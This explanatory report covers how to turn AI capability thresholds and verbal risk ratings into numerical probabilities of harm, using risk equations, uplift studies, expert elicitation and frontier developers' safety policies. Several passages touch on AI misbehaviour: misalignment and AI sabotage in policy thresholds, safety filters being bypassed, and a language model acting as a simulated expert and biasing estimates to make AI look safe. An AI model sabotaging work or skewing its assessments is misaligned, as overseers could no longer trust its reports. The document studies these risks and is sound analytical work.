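P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused | exists) × P(harm occurs | misused)

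The vertical bar means "given that", so the second factor is the chance of misuse if the capability exists. For the extortion, an assessor might estimate a 90% chance that a model can break into such a company's network, a 20% chance that criminals then use it against this company within the year, and a 20% chance that the attack causes a severe loss. These figures are also invented. Their product is 3.6%, which is again in likelihood level 7.

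Splitting makes each question easier to research, but it doesn't make the answer more precise. If an assessor can estimate each of the three factors only to within a tenfold range, their product has a 1,000-fold range. The steps must also match the evidence. In an example from Wisakanto and colleagues, testers get past a safety filter 30% of the time, and that rate is treated as only partial evidence for the relevant step. A criminal can try more than once, and after ten independent attempts at that rate, the chance of at least one success is 97%.

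When assessors disagree, they compare their reasons and revise their estimates, and the method then uses the highest revised estimate. This is meant to avoid underestimating the danger, which is sensible when deciding what to investigate. But it makes the results deliberately pessimistic, so a company that multiplies them to calculate expected loss will overstate it. The summary for each part of a system also shows the highest risk level among its scenarios, so ten scenarios at level 4 produce the same summary as one.

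Wisakanto and colleagues also acknowledge that people find it hard to tell one very low probability from another, that estimates of events that have never happened are hard to check, and that a second team might not reproduce the results. They had experts from established fields of risk assessment review the method, but the spreadsheet was still in its first user tests when they published it. There is no evidence yet that the bands assessors choose contain the true probabilities.

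### From two bands to an expected loss

The invented bands of 1–10% a year for "unlikely" and $10 million to $100 million for "severe" let the company calculate an expected annual loss, which it could not do from the words alone. That loss is at least 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, and at most 10% of $100 million, or $10 million. The result spans a factor of 100 because each band spans a factor of ten.

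To get a single figure, the company has to assume something about where in the bands the true values lie. Here are three common choices:

| Assumption | Average probability | Average loss | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric midpoints | 3.2% | $31.6 million | $1.0 million |
| Log-uniform distributions | 3.9% | $39.1 million | $1.5 million |
| Uniform distributions | 5.5% | $55 million | $3.0 million |

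The geometric midpoint of a band is the square root of the product of its two ends. For a loss between $10 million and $100 million, it is about $32 million, which is a factor of about 3.2 from each end. A uniform distribution makes intervals of equal width equally likely, so a loss between $90 million and $100 million is as probable as one between $10 million and $20 million. A log-uniform distribution makes intervals equally likely if the ratio of their upper to lower ends is the same, so a loss between $10 million and $20 million is as probable as one between $50 million and $100 million (30% each). Its average over a band from a to b is (b − a) / ln(b/a), which is about $39 million for this loss.

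The average of a log-uniform distribution is higher than its geometric midpoint. Half of the distribution lies on each side of the midpoint, but the values above it are further away in dollars than the values below it. Multiplying midpoints therefore underestimates the expected loss, even if the log-uniform distribution is correct.

The threefold difference can easily change a decision. If better backups would remove the risk entirely and cost $2 million a year, they would be worth buying at an expected loss of $3.0 million but not at $1.5 million. Yet the raters never chose between the two distributions, and whoever set up the spreadsheet may have made the choice without noticing. The choice also affects the chance of losing more than $50 million in a year, which is 1.2% with log-uniform distributions and 3.1% with uniform ones.

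For losses, the log-uniform distribution is usually the better default, because small losses tend to be more common than large ones and people who choose a band whose top is ten times its bottom are already thinking in ratios. If the rater can add a best guess, or say that losses above $50 million would be very unusual, the company should use that information instead of the default. It should also publish the full range of $100,000 to $10 million next to any single figure.

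The calculations for the two distributions also assume that the probability and the loss are independent, but they may be related. For example, a more capable AI model could make extortion both more likely and more expensive. If a higher probability always came with a larger loss, the log-uniform figure would rise from $1.5 million to $2.1 million. If it always came with a smaller loss, the figure would fall to $1.0 million.

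The choice of distribution matters more when the band is wider. Suppose the company extends the loss band to $10 billion because it cannot rule out an extortion that also shuts down its customers. The geometric midpoints now give an expected loss of $10 million a year, the log-uniform distributions give $57 million, and the uniform ones give $275 million. The highest figure is now more than 27 times the lowest, up from three times. Bands for catastrophic AI risks are often this wide or wider, so the assumed distribution can affect the answer more than anything the experts said. When a risk has many uncertain steps, analysts usually replace these formulas with simulation, but they still have to choose the distributions.

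### Learning the range from outcomes

A company that has kept its old risk registers could find out what its ratings mean by checking how often the rated risks occurred. In an invented example, managers rated 300 risks "unlikely" and 12 of them occurred within a year. The observed rate is 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 7%, so a band of 1–10% fits well. This works even if every manager had a different number in mind, because it measures how they used the word. The company needs clear records of what counted as each risk occurring, and the method assumes that managers will keep rating risks in the same way.

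In software security, where data are plentiful, ratings already have numerical ranges. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives each flaw a severity score from 0 to 10, based on questions such as whether an attacker needs a password and how much data the flaw exposes. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are rated "high" and scores of 9.0 or more "critical". The scores don't estimate how likely an attack is, and FIRST, the association of security teams that maintains CVSS, tells users that they measure severity, not risk. Many organisations have still used them to decide which flaws to fix first.

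FIRST also publishes the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. The estimates come from a statistical model rather than from asking experts what "high" means. The model was trained on records of attacks that security companies had detected and on facts about each flaw, such as its age, the software it affects and whether anyone has published code to exploit it. The estimates are updated daily, and within a month it is clear which flaws were attacked.

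FIRST compared the two systems using data from October 2023. Of every 1,000 known flaws, attackers exploited about 28. An organisation that fixed everything with a CVSS score of 7 or more would have fixed 574 flaws, including 23 of the 28. Fixing everything with an EPSS probability of at least 10% would have meant 27 fixes, including 18 of the 28. The CVSS rule missed fewer exploited flaws but required about 21 times as many fixes. Which rule is better depends on how much harm an attack through a missed flaw would do, and neither system estimates that.

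EPSS has other limits that matter to a company copying its numbers into a register. A probability of 5% means a 5% chance that the contributing security companies will see an attempt somewhere. Any one company's chance of being attacked may be much lower, and the attempt may fail. The model also cannot learn from undetected attacks, because they never enter the data.

Catastrophic AI risks have no comparable records. EPSS can be trained on thousands of exploited flaws catalogued in the same format, but no AI system has yet caused a pandemic or taken down a national power grid. Pooling companies' risk registers would still yield few events. If 1,000 companies each tracked one risk with an annual probability of one in 10,000 for ten years, they would see it happen once on average, with a 37% chance of never seeing it, even if the risks were independent. A serious warning may also lead people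 to prevent the harm, so its absence from the records wouldn't show that the estimate was too high.

The earlier steps of a catastrophe are more common than the final one. Criminals send phishing emails, break into networks and try to get past the safeguards of AI models every day, so a company can estimate the probabilities of those steps from the outcomes of past attempts, though it has to estimate the probability of the final step by other means.

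## How can a capability threshold be linked to a probability of harm?

A capability threshold describes only what a model can do. To link it to a probability of harm, someone has to estimate who would use that capability to cause harm, how often they would try, what else would have to go right for them, and how much damage they would do.

### What the thresholds say

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the safety policy of the company that makes the Claude models. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, has four thresholds:

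- A model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage.
- A well-resourced team developing a new weapon of this kind could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds. The harm would have to be comparable to COVID-19 or worse.
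- People rely heavily on AI systems and give them access to sensitive assets, and it is plausible that these systems could carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
- Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed and automated research is a plausible reason for much of the change.

These definitions contain parts of a risk model. The one for new weapons describes the attackers and the severity, and Anthropic sets a baseline by comparing the team with one that has only the best AI models of 2023. But the definitions use "significantly", "serious potential" and "plausible" where a risk model would use numbers. The doubling is a number, but it measures the speed of research rather than the harm that might follow.

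For the weapons thresholds, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that attackers will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. Whether uplift counts as significant can depend on whether it is measured in relative or absolute terms. If a model raised the annual chance of an attack from 0.1% to 0.2%, it would double the risk while adding only a tenth of a percentage point.

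The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two capability levels. A model has "high" capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "critical" capability if it could open new ones. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. According to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), OpenAI paused parts of the development of its Astra model in August 2026 after the model crossed the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Several thresholds in Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework come closer to describing risk, because they refer to additional expected harm on a severe scale, but they don't include a probability.

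Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) object in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that such frameworks set thresholds for capabilities rather than for risks. But according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy matched capability levels with the safeguards it thought would keep catastrophic risk "at an acceptable level". Judging that a safeguard makes the risk from a capability acceptable involves a rough estimate of the remaining risk, even if nobody writes it down.

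### What the risk reports add

Anthropic now also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Its policy requires each report to assess the risk that remains after safeguards, for each danger and overall, and to explain whether the benefits justify it. When it introduced these reports in February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that they would "quantify risk".

In the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the headings of the main claims give likelihoods in words. One claim is that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) is "very unlikely". Another is that catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The argument is structured like a risk model, with one judgement about whether the misalignment exists and another about whether Anthropic would stop the harm, but readers must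 assign numbers to the phrases before they can calculate a risk. A reader who takes them to mean a 1% chance of misalignment and a 70% chance of stopping the harm would get a 0.3% chance of misalignment whose harm Anthropic fails to stop. A reader who takes them to mean 10% and 50% would get 5%, about 17 times as much.

The overall ratings are also ordinal, so they don't show how much a risk has changed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report on ai.rud.is, notes that the rating for misalignment rose from "very low" to "low" and that none of the ratings Anthropic raised went above "low". The underlying risk might have risen by half or by a factor of 100.

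Outsiders can still challenge a verbal rating. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the February report's claim that the catastrophic risk from automated research was "very low" and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported it. If the report had given a number, METR could have been more specific, for instance by arguing that the evidence supported a risk below 1% but not below 0.1%.

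### The risk equation

Murray and colleagues, who work at the organisation SaferAI, propose a six-step method for getting from a capability to an estimate of harm. In the first four steps, analysts choose scenarios, break each one into factors, estimate the risk without AI, and choose the evidence that will show what AI changes. Experts then estimate the uplift, and a simulation combines their estimates. For a single scenario, the factors multiply:

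Expected annual loss = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × loss per success

In a hypothetical case, twenty criminal groups each try to extort five companies a year, which makes 100 attempts. To succeed, a group has to get into the network, reach the important files before anyone notices, and persuade the company to pay. The probabilities of these steps are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.4, given that any earlier steps succeeded. Their product is 0.05, so about five attempts succeed each year. If each successful attempt causes a $2 million loss, the expected loss is $10 million a year.

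If an AI model makes the groups better at reaching the files and raises the middle probability to 0.35, the chance of success rises to 7% and the expected loss to $14 million. If the model also saves enough time for each group to make ten attempts a year instead of five, the expected loss rises to $28 million.

| | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Successes per year | Expected annual loss |
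|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 100 | 5% | 5 | $10 million |
| Better at the middle step | 100 | 7% | 7 | $14 million |
| Twice as many attempts | 200 | 5% | 10 | $20 million |
| Both | 200 | 7% | 14 | $28 million |

A developer might reasonably set its threshold at the middle step, since that step has the lowest chance of success. A model that raised that chance to 0.35 might cross the threshold, and the developer would add safeguards. A second model might be no better than the criminals at reaching files but write convincing messages and working code so quickly that the criminals could attack twice as many companies. This second model would stay below the threshold, although it would add $10 million a year to the expected loss, compared with $4 million for the first.

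The two effects add $4 million and $10 million separately but $18 million together, because the extra attempts also succeed more often. Assessors who consider each ability in isolation can therefore judge each increase tolerable and miss that the total is intolerable.

A model can add only so much risk by improving a single step. If the middle step has a 0.25 probability of success, raising it to 1 would only quadruple the expected loss. Murray and colleagues don't estimate uplift for cyberattack steps that already succeed more than 85% of the time, since even certain success would raise the risk by less than 18%. The number of attempts has no such limit, which is a good reason to study it at least as carefully as the model's skill.

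The number of actors also needs care. Suppose AI tempts 20 inexperienced groups into extortion, and each makes five attempts a year, like the experienced groups, but succeeds only 1% of the time. This doubles the number of groups but adds only one success a year, or $2 million. Applying the experienced groups' 5% success rate to all 40 groups would give an increase of $10 million. It is safer to treat the newcomers as a separate scenario. The opposite mistake is to hold the number of groups fixed while attacks become easier. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model this connection, though they expect more criminals to try as the chance of success rises.

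None of these extortions is a catastrophe, so the company or developer has to add another step to estimate the probability of one. Suppose that one successful attack in 1,000 spreads through shared software and costs more than $1 billion, the figure in California's SB 53, on top of the ordinary losses. The expected number of such events is then 0.005 a year without AI, 0.007 with the better middle step and 0.014 with both effects. Expected numbers this small are almost equal to the probability of at least one event, so the annual chance of a catastrophe rises from about 0.5% to 1.4%. The answer is proportional to the one-in-1,000 figure, which would probably have weaker evidence behind it than anything else in the calculation.

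### Safeguards as a factor

A developer's safeguards can enter the equation as the share of attackers who get the model's help despite them. If that share is a quarter, five of the 20 groups make ten attempts a year, each with a 7% chance of success, and cause $7 million in losses. The other 15 continue as before and cause $7.5 million. The total is $14.5 million, compared with $28 million if every group had the model's help and $10 million if none did.

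Safeguards on a model reduce only the uplift. Even perfect safeguards would leave the $10 million that criminals took without the model, whereas better backups at the companies would reduce the whole sum. If defenders also used AI, and it helped companies refuse to pay so that the last step succeeded 20% of the time instead of 40%, the $28 million would fall to $14 million. The equation expresses the effects of all these measures in the same unit, so a developer can compare them. A capability threshold can't be used for this comparison because the measures don't change the model's ability.

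### Choosing the scenarios

The invented case covers one kind of criminal, one kind of victim and one kind of attack. Murray and colleagues build a list of scenarios by combining these three features, which they call actor, target and vector. For actors, they use a scale by the research organisation RAND that runs from amateur hackers to the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. They take targets from official lists of critical infrastructure, such as hospitals and banks, and vectors from research on real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks.

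Together these lists give 560 combinations, far too many to model. The researchers discard implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded military targets, and favour those that have been common in the past. They also make sure the remaining scenarios cover how AI could improve attacks, increase their number and make new kinds possible.

Favouring common attacks is sensible for a forecast of the next 12 months, the period Murray and colleagues have in mind. But it could leave out the attacks that worry people most. Murray and colleagues give the example of AI agents that attack self-driving cars with AI-written worms. The chosen scenarios also account for only part of the losses from cybercrime, so to estimate the total, the analyst has to estimate what share they represent. That share may change if AI helps some kinds of attack more than others.

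### How finely to divide an attack

Within each scenario, the probability of success usually has to be split into the most steps. Narrow steps are easier to match with tests of an AI model, and they show where a defence would help most. But splitting has drawbacks beyond the multiplying errors described earlier. An expert asked whether a state's hackers would get into a network can draw on everything they know about past break-ins. If the analyst instead lists particular ways in, the list will leave some out. Experts who estimate narrow steps may also imagine different attacks, so the product of their estimates may not match any attack that could happen.

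Murray and colleagues therefore stop splitting a step once an expert can estimate its probability and the model captures each way AI could affect it. They also leave a step whole if data on its overall success rate already exist. Steps that help the attacker but aren't required don't belong in the chain, nor do steps that repeat an earlier obstacle. In the extortion case, "reach the files before anyone notices" already includes avoiding the company's alarms. An analyst who added "avoid the alarms" as a fourth step, with a probability of 0.5, would count the same obstacle twice and wrongly halve the estimated risk.

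### Estimating the baseline

The next step is to estimate the baseline, which Murray and colleagues define as the risk from attackers who make little or no use of AI. They estimate each factor from historical rates, incident reports and case studies, then ask a specialist to review the result. To check that reviewers were paying attention, they falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert, along with the reasoning behind them. The expert objected to all three, which is encouraging, but this was only one person, and noticing a planted error is easier than knowing the right value.

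A baseline without AI is also getting harder to observe. Criminals already use language models, so this year's crime figures include some of the uplift that the analyst wants to measure. Figures from before 2023 include less of it, but companies' defences and criminals' habits have changed since then for other reasons. If the invented $14 million were the latest annual figure and an analyst used it as the baseline, the estimated uplift from both effects would fall from $18 million to $14 million. The usual baseline doesn't apply to loss of control, where an AI system itself causes the harm, because that harm couldn't happen without the system.

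Murray and colleagues use "marginal risk" to mean the risk added by the use of AI, but developers sometimes consider only the risk that their own systems add to that posed by other AI systems. Anthropic's policy, for example, uses "marginal risk analysis" for an argument that its own systems add relatively little to the risks that other AI systems already pose. The two measures can give very different results. Suppose AI has raised extortion losses from $10 million to $28 million. If one developer withdrew its model, criminals would switch to a rival's, and losses would fall only to $27 million. That developer's marginal risk is $1 million by Anthropic's definition, although AI as a whole has added $18 million. If three developers each reported $1 million, their reports would together account for only a sixth of the increase. Anthropic's policy does require it to acknowledge when its models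 pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if its own contribution is small.

### Choosing the evidence

After setting the baseline, the analyst needs evidence of what a particular AI model changes. Murray and colleagues call this evidence key risk indicators, which are measurable quantities relevant to a factor in the equation. They consider four kinds: red-teaming, in which experts try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model; uplift studies, in which people attempt a task with and without AI help; reports of real incidents; and benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that any model can attempt.

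The researchers chose benchmarks because they are cheap and can be run on every model, though they consider red-teaming and uplift studies more comprehensive. They match each step of an attack with the benchmark whose tasks resemble it most and order the tasks by difficulty. Experts then estimate how likely the step would be if a given task were the hardest the model could solve. This turns a test score into a probability, such as the 0.35 in the extortion case.

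A benchmark can help link a capability threshold to a probability of harm only while models still fail some of it. Once they solve almost all of it, the score gives only a lower bound on their ability, so an estimate based on it will stay the same while the risk rises. According to ai.rud.is, models already solve almost all of the best task-based tests of automated research in Anthropic's August report.

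Benchmarks also provide little evidence about how many people will use a model for crime. Developers' records of misuse are better evidence. In a September threat report, Anthropic (2026) described operations that it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas including cyberattacks, fraud and biological misuse. Only one of the cases involved its Fable or Mythos-class models. Attackers may have had less access to those models or less time with them, but a count of attempts that included only the most capable models would have missed nearly all of these cases. Case studies don't give a rate of misuse, though. To estimate one, a developer would also have to publish how many operations it detected and estimate how many it missed.

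### A test result is uncertain evidence

The calculation so far assumes that the analyst knows what the model can do, but tests can underestimate or overestimate its abilities. A model may fail because testers didn't try hard enough to get its best work, or pass because the tasks were easier than a real attack. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn that inadequate benchmarks may create a false sense of security. Small samples add chance error. Murray and colleagues count a task as solved if the model succeeds more than nine times in ten, but a model that succeeds in nine of ten trials could have a true success rate anywhere from about 60% to 98%.

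Suppose, in another invented example, that developers think there is a 30% chance that a new model can raise the middle step of the extortion to 0.35. Their test detects the ability in 80% of models that have it and wrongly reports it in 10% of models that don't. If the model passes, the probability that it has the ability is

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 77%

If the model fails, the probability is 9%. Assuming the number of attempts doesn't change, the expected loss is $13.1 million after a pass and about $10.3 million after a fail. A threshold policy would treat these results as "yes" and "no", while the estimate includes the remaining uncertainty. This matters because 9% is too high to ignore when the harm is a pandemic.

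It has been hard to tell whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold for automated research. In February, Anthropic decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but conceded that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The August report put the acceleration of AI progress below the current threshold, a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, which had access to the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

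On November 10, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, which the policy allows. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a separate METR study estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. With a range that wide around a threshold of two, a little new evidence can change the verdict from "not met" to "met", but it should barely change an estimate of the risk, because the risk is nearly the same at a factor of 1.97 as at 2.03.

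### From an uplift study to the chance of an epidemic

Uplift studies measure something closer to harm than benchmarks do, because they show what people can achieve with a model's help. Righetti (2025) and Halstead and Righetti (2025), whose work Murray and colleagues describe, estimated how hypothetical results from such studies and from benchmarks would affect catastrophic risks. In one case, they supposed that the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could produce a pathogen as complex as influenza rose by 10 percentage points with AI. They then estimated how much this would raise the probability of a scenario such as an epidemic started by a lone terrorist.

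These estimates describe what would follow if a study found that AI had such an effect, not whether it has had one. A developer could therefore work out which result would be alarming and publish that figure before running the study.

The conversion is simple arithmetic, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one lone attacker every five years tries to start an epidemic, 1% of these attackers have the necessary skill, and a skilled attempt has a 5% chance of causing an epidemic. The annual probability is 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.01%. If AI raises the skilled share by 10 percentage points, to 11%, the annual probability rises to 0.11%. If an epidemic kills one million people on average, the extra 0.1 percentage points mean 1,000 more expected deaths a year.

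If 20% of attackers already had the skill, the same 10-point increase would raise the annual probability from 0.2% to 0.3%. The absolute increase is still 0.1 percentage points, but the risk becomes 1.5 times as large instead of 11 times. A developer can therefore use the 10-point increase to estimate how many more deaths to expect, without knowing how many attackers were already skilled. But if it has promised to keep attackers from becoming "significantly more likely" to succeed, it has to decide whether that refers to the absolute increase or the ratio.

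The calculation also assumes that undergraduates in a study resemble people who would commit mass murder. Attackers might be less skilled, or more persistent, and they would have to get past the model's safeguards, which researchers may have switched off for the study. If the prospect of AI help encouraged twice as many people to try, the annual probability would rise from 0.11% to 0.22%. As with extortion, a study of skill alone would not detect that increase in attempts.

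The number of attempts and the chance that a skilled attempt succeeds are the hardest figures to check. Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk. This bound is loose, because twenty years without an epidemic of this kind would rule out only annual probabilities above about 14% (with 95% confidence), and 14% is more than 1,000 times the invented baseline.

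## How do experts supply numbers that no data set contains?

No record shows how often criminals would succeed in writing malware with an AI model that hasn't been released yet. Analysts who need such a number for a risk model ask people who know the field. Asking informally tends to produce poor estimates, because experts interpret the question differently, defer to the most senior person in the room and give ranges that are too narrow. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for collecting and combining numerical judgements while limiting these problems.

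### The IDEA protocol

For their AI risk models, Murray and colleagues use a procedure called IDEA, which stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". It is a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the others' answers in between. IDEA has four steps:

1. Each expert reads the same background material and answers alone, giving reasons.
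2. The experts see one another's answers and discuss them with a facilitator. They try to clear up ambiguities and share evidence, and they don't have to agree.
3. Each expert gives a revised answer.
4. The analyst combines the revised answers mathematically.

For each quantity, experts give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two bounds. Letting experts choose their own confidence level is meant to reduce overconfidence, since many people asked for a 90% range give one that is much too narrow.

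Suppose an expert puts the chance that criminals reach a company's files at 35% and is 70% confident that the true value lies between 25% and 60%. (This example is invented, as are the next two.) Another expert may have stated a confidence of 90%, so the analyst has to convert both ranges to the same confidence level. A simple method is to widen each side of the first range in proportion. At 90% confidence, the lower bound becomes 35 − 10 × (90/70) = 22%, and the upper bound becomes 35 + 25 × (90/70) = 67%. Murray and colleagues instead fit a probability distribution to each expert's answers.

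When the probabilities are small, the estimate can depend heavily on how the analyst combines the experts' answers. If five experts put the annual chance of a disaster at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.1%, 1% and 5%, the median is 0.1% and the mean is 1.2%. About four-fifths of the mean comes from the most worried expert, while the median would still be 0.1% if that expert had said 50%.

### Weighting experts by their accuracy

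Analysts who use IDEA often give every expert the same weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke devised a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions whose answers only the analyst knows. For each question, an expert gives a median and a 90% range, meaning the truth should have a 5% chance of falling below the range and a 5% chance of falling above it.

The analyst then counts how often the true answers fell below the range, in its lower part, in its upper part and above it. The expert's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. A second score rewards narrow ranges, because a well-calibrated expert can still give ranges too wide to be useful. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff.

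Suppose two experts each answer ten test questions. The first expert's four counts are 1, 4, 4 and 1, which gives a calibration score of about 0.83. The second expert's are 3, 2, 2 and 3, so the truth fell outside the range six times, when one was expected, and the score is about 0.002. The second expert's ranges may be narrower, but rarely enough to offset a 400-fold difference in calibration. If the first expert then puts a step in an attack at 30% and the second puts it at 60%, equal weights give 45% and Cooke's method gives 30%.

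The method works only if the test questions require the same kind of judgement as the real question. An expert could know last year's ransomware statistics very well and still be a poor judge of what next year's models will let criminals do. For AI catastrophes, the test questions have to be about steps that would come before the catastrophe, for example by asking experts to predict the results of experiments that haven't been published yet.

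### The Cybench pilot

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried IDEA on a single step of a cyberattack. In their scenario, a criminal group has used targeted phishing emails to get into a large US company's systems and now has to create and deploy malware. Professional forecasters in another study had estimated a 25% chance of success at this step without AI. The researchers gave their experts this figure and asked what the chance would be if the group had full access to a language model that could solve a particular task but nothing harder.

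The tasks came from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles. Its creators recorded how long the fastest human team took to solve each puzzle, which gives a rough measure of difficulty. The pilot used five puzzles that were relevant to malware, and the experts worked in two groups. These are the averages of their revised answers, calculated from the individual estimates that the researchers published:

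| Hardest task the model can solve | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B | All experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse a malicious script | 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| Exploit a flaw in a network tool | 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| Get past a filter on Python commands | 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| Escape from a restricted Python program | 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
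| Get past a web application's firewall | 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

The researchers concluded that the models of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the whole benchmark would raise it to 40–65%. In a risk model that multiplies its factors, going from 25% to 58% at this step would multiply the expected loss by 2.3. Group A's figure would multiply it by 2.9, and Group B's by only 1.5.

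The averages for the three hardest tasks come from only five people, three in Group A and two in Group B. Of 20 people invited, 11 accepted, but two couldn't attend and two left after an hour. The researchers excluded two more experts after conversations following the workshop confirmed that they had misunderstood the question. Participants had 15 minutes per task, including the discussion. Some said that seeing the tasks in order of difficulty had pushed them to raise their estimate each time.

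The discussions changed people's answers. One expert in Group B went from 75% to 30% on the first task. In Group A, one expert raised their estimate for the fourth task from 40% to 55% after seeing that the other two had said 55% and 60%. But the groups settled on different arguments. Group A thought that many criminals have limited skills, so a model that could solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that real malware development involves many connected problems that puzzles leave out, and that few people know how to use a model well for such work. The groups disagreed about what Cybench results mean, so more results wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

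Models have improved greatly since the pilot. When the researchers wrote it up, the best models could reliably solve most puzzles that took the fastest humans up to about half an hour, but few harder ones. By late 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve 55–60% of the benchmark. Given the progress since then, the best models of late 2026 can probably solve nearly all of it, and if so, the 40–65% estimate applies to them. Once models reach that level, the mapping can't reflect any further rise in risk unless the researchers ask experts about harder tasks.

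### Experts played by a language model

The pilot covered one step. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modeled nine kinds of attack, which required thousands of estimates. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached agreed to take part. These experts worked on a single scenario, in which criminals encrypt a small company's files and threaten to publish stolen copies. The scenario had ten factors with five benchmark tasks each, so a full set would have been 50 estimates per expert, each with bounds and reasons. A single scenario can take experts up to a month of part-time work.

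The nine experts varied in how well they judged their own uncertainty. An expert whose estimate is far from the rest of the group's should usually give a wider range, unless they have information the others lack. The correlation between the width of an expert's range and their distance from the group average was 0.8 for one expert and 0.08 for another. One expert's estimate for a factor with AI help was only a third of the baseline figure without it, which the expert had apparently overlooked.

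For the other eight scenarios, the researchers simulated experts by prompting Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds. The model analysed each benchmark task, made an estimate and then checked that estimate for overconfidence. Both the humans and the simulated experts assessed the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of criminals or the loss per attack, were up to 70% lower. The humans also expected a larger total increase in risk, in some cases more than ten times as large.

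The factors multiply, so differences in each one compound. If two quantities are each 70% lower, their product is 91% lower, or about one-eleventh as large. Estimates can therefore agree closely on the probabilities but differ widely on the total. Quantities, unlike probabilities, also have no upper limit, so estimates of them can diverge more easily.

The simulated experts also made mistakes. They sometimes gave a lower risk for a model that could solve a harder task, although they had been told that it could solve all the easier ones. In two of the nine scenarios, including spying by the most capable states, current AI lowered the estimated risk. The simulated experts had argued that AI tools could mislead attackers and slow them down, but the researchers also found a statistical cause. The baseline ranges often had a long tail of high values, and the simulated experts replaced them with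 narrower, more symmetric ones, which lowered the average.

Using a language model to estimate the danger from language models may also be circular. Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated the experts, and its Cybench score helped to define "current AI" in the risk models. If it is wrong about how much models like itself can help criminals, the same error will affect every estimate, and asking five personas won't reveal it, because all five are the same model. The personas' estimates varied less than the human experts' did. A model could also bias the results to make AI look safe, though there is no sign that this happened here.

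The researchers tried to check the simulated experts. One human specialist reviewed all their uplift estimates for implausible values, and in separate tests the estimates responded sensibly to changes in attackers' skill and companies' defences. Compared with the earlier pilot, the simulated experts closely matched one of the two human groups, and the researchers describe them as similar to the more conservative human experts. But this shows only that the model can reproduce one side of a human disagreement. To find out whether simulated experts are accurate, researchers have to test them on questions whose answers become known later and weren't in the model's training data. For now, their best use is to find which factors matter most, so that human experts can spend their time on those.

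### Forecasts of an epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Participants estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, then estimated it again assuming that AI had reached certain abilities by early 2026.

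The median expert gave a baseline of 0.3%, which rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The median was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but it fell to 0.4% if AI models also had safeguards and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Superforecasters gave similar answers about the effect of AI abilities.

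Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. Asking "what if" separately from "when" limited the effect of this error, because the 1.5% estimate didn't depend on the date the experts expected, though it still depended on what they imagined such an AI could do outside the test.

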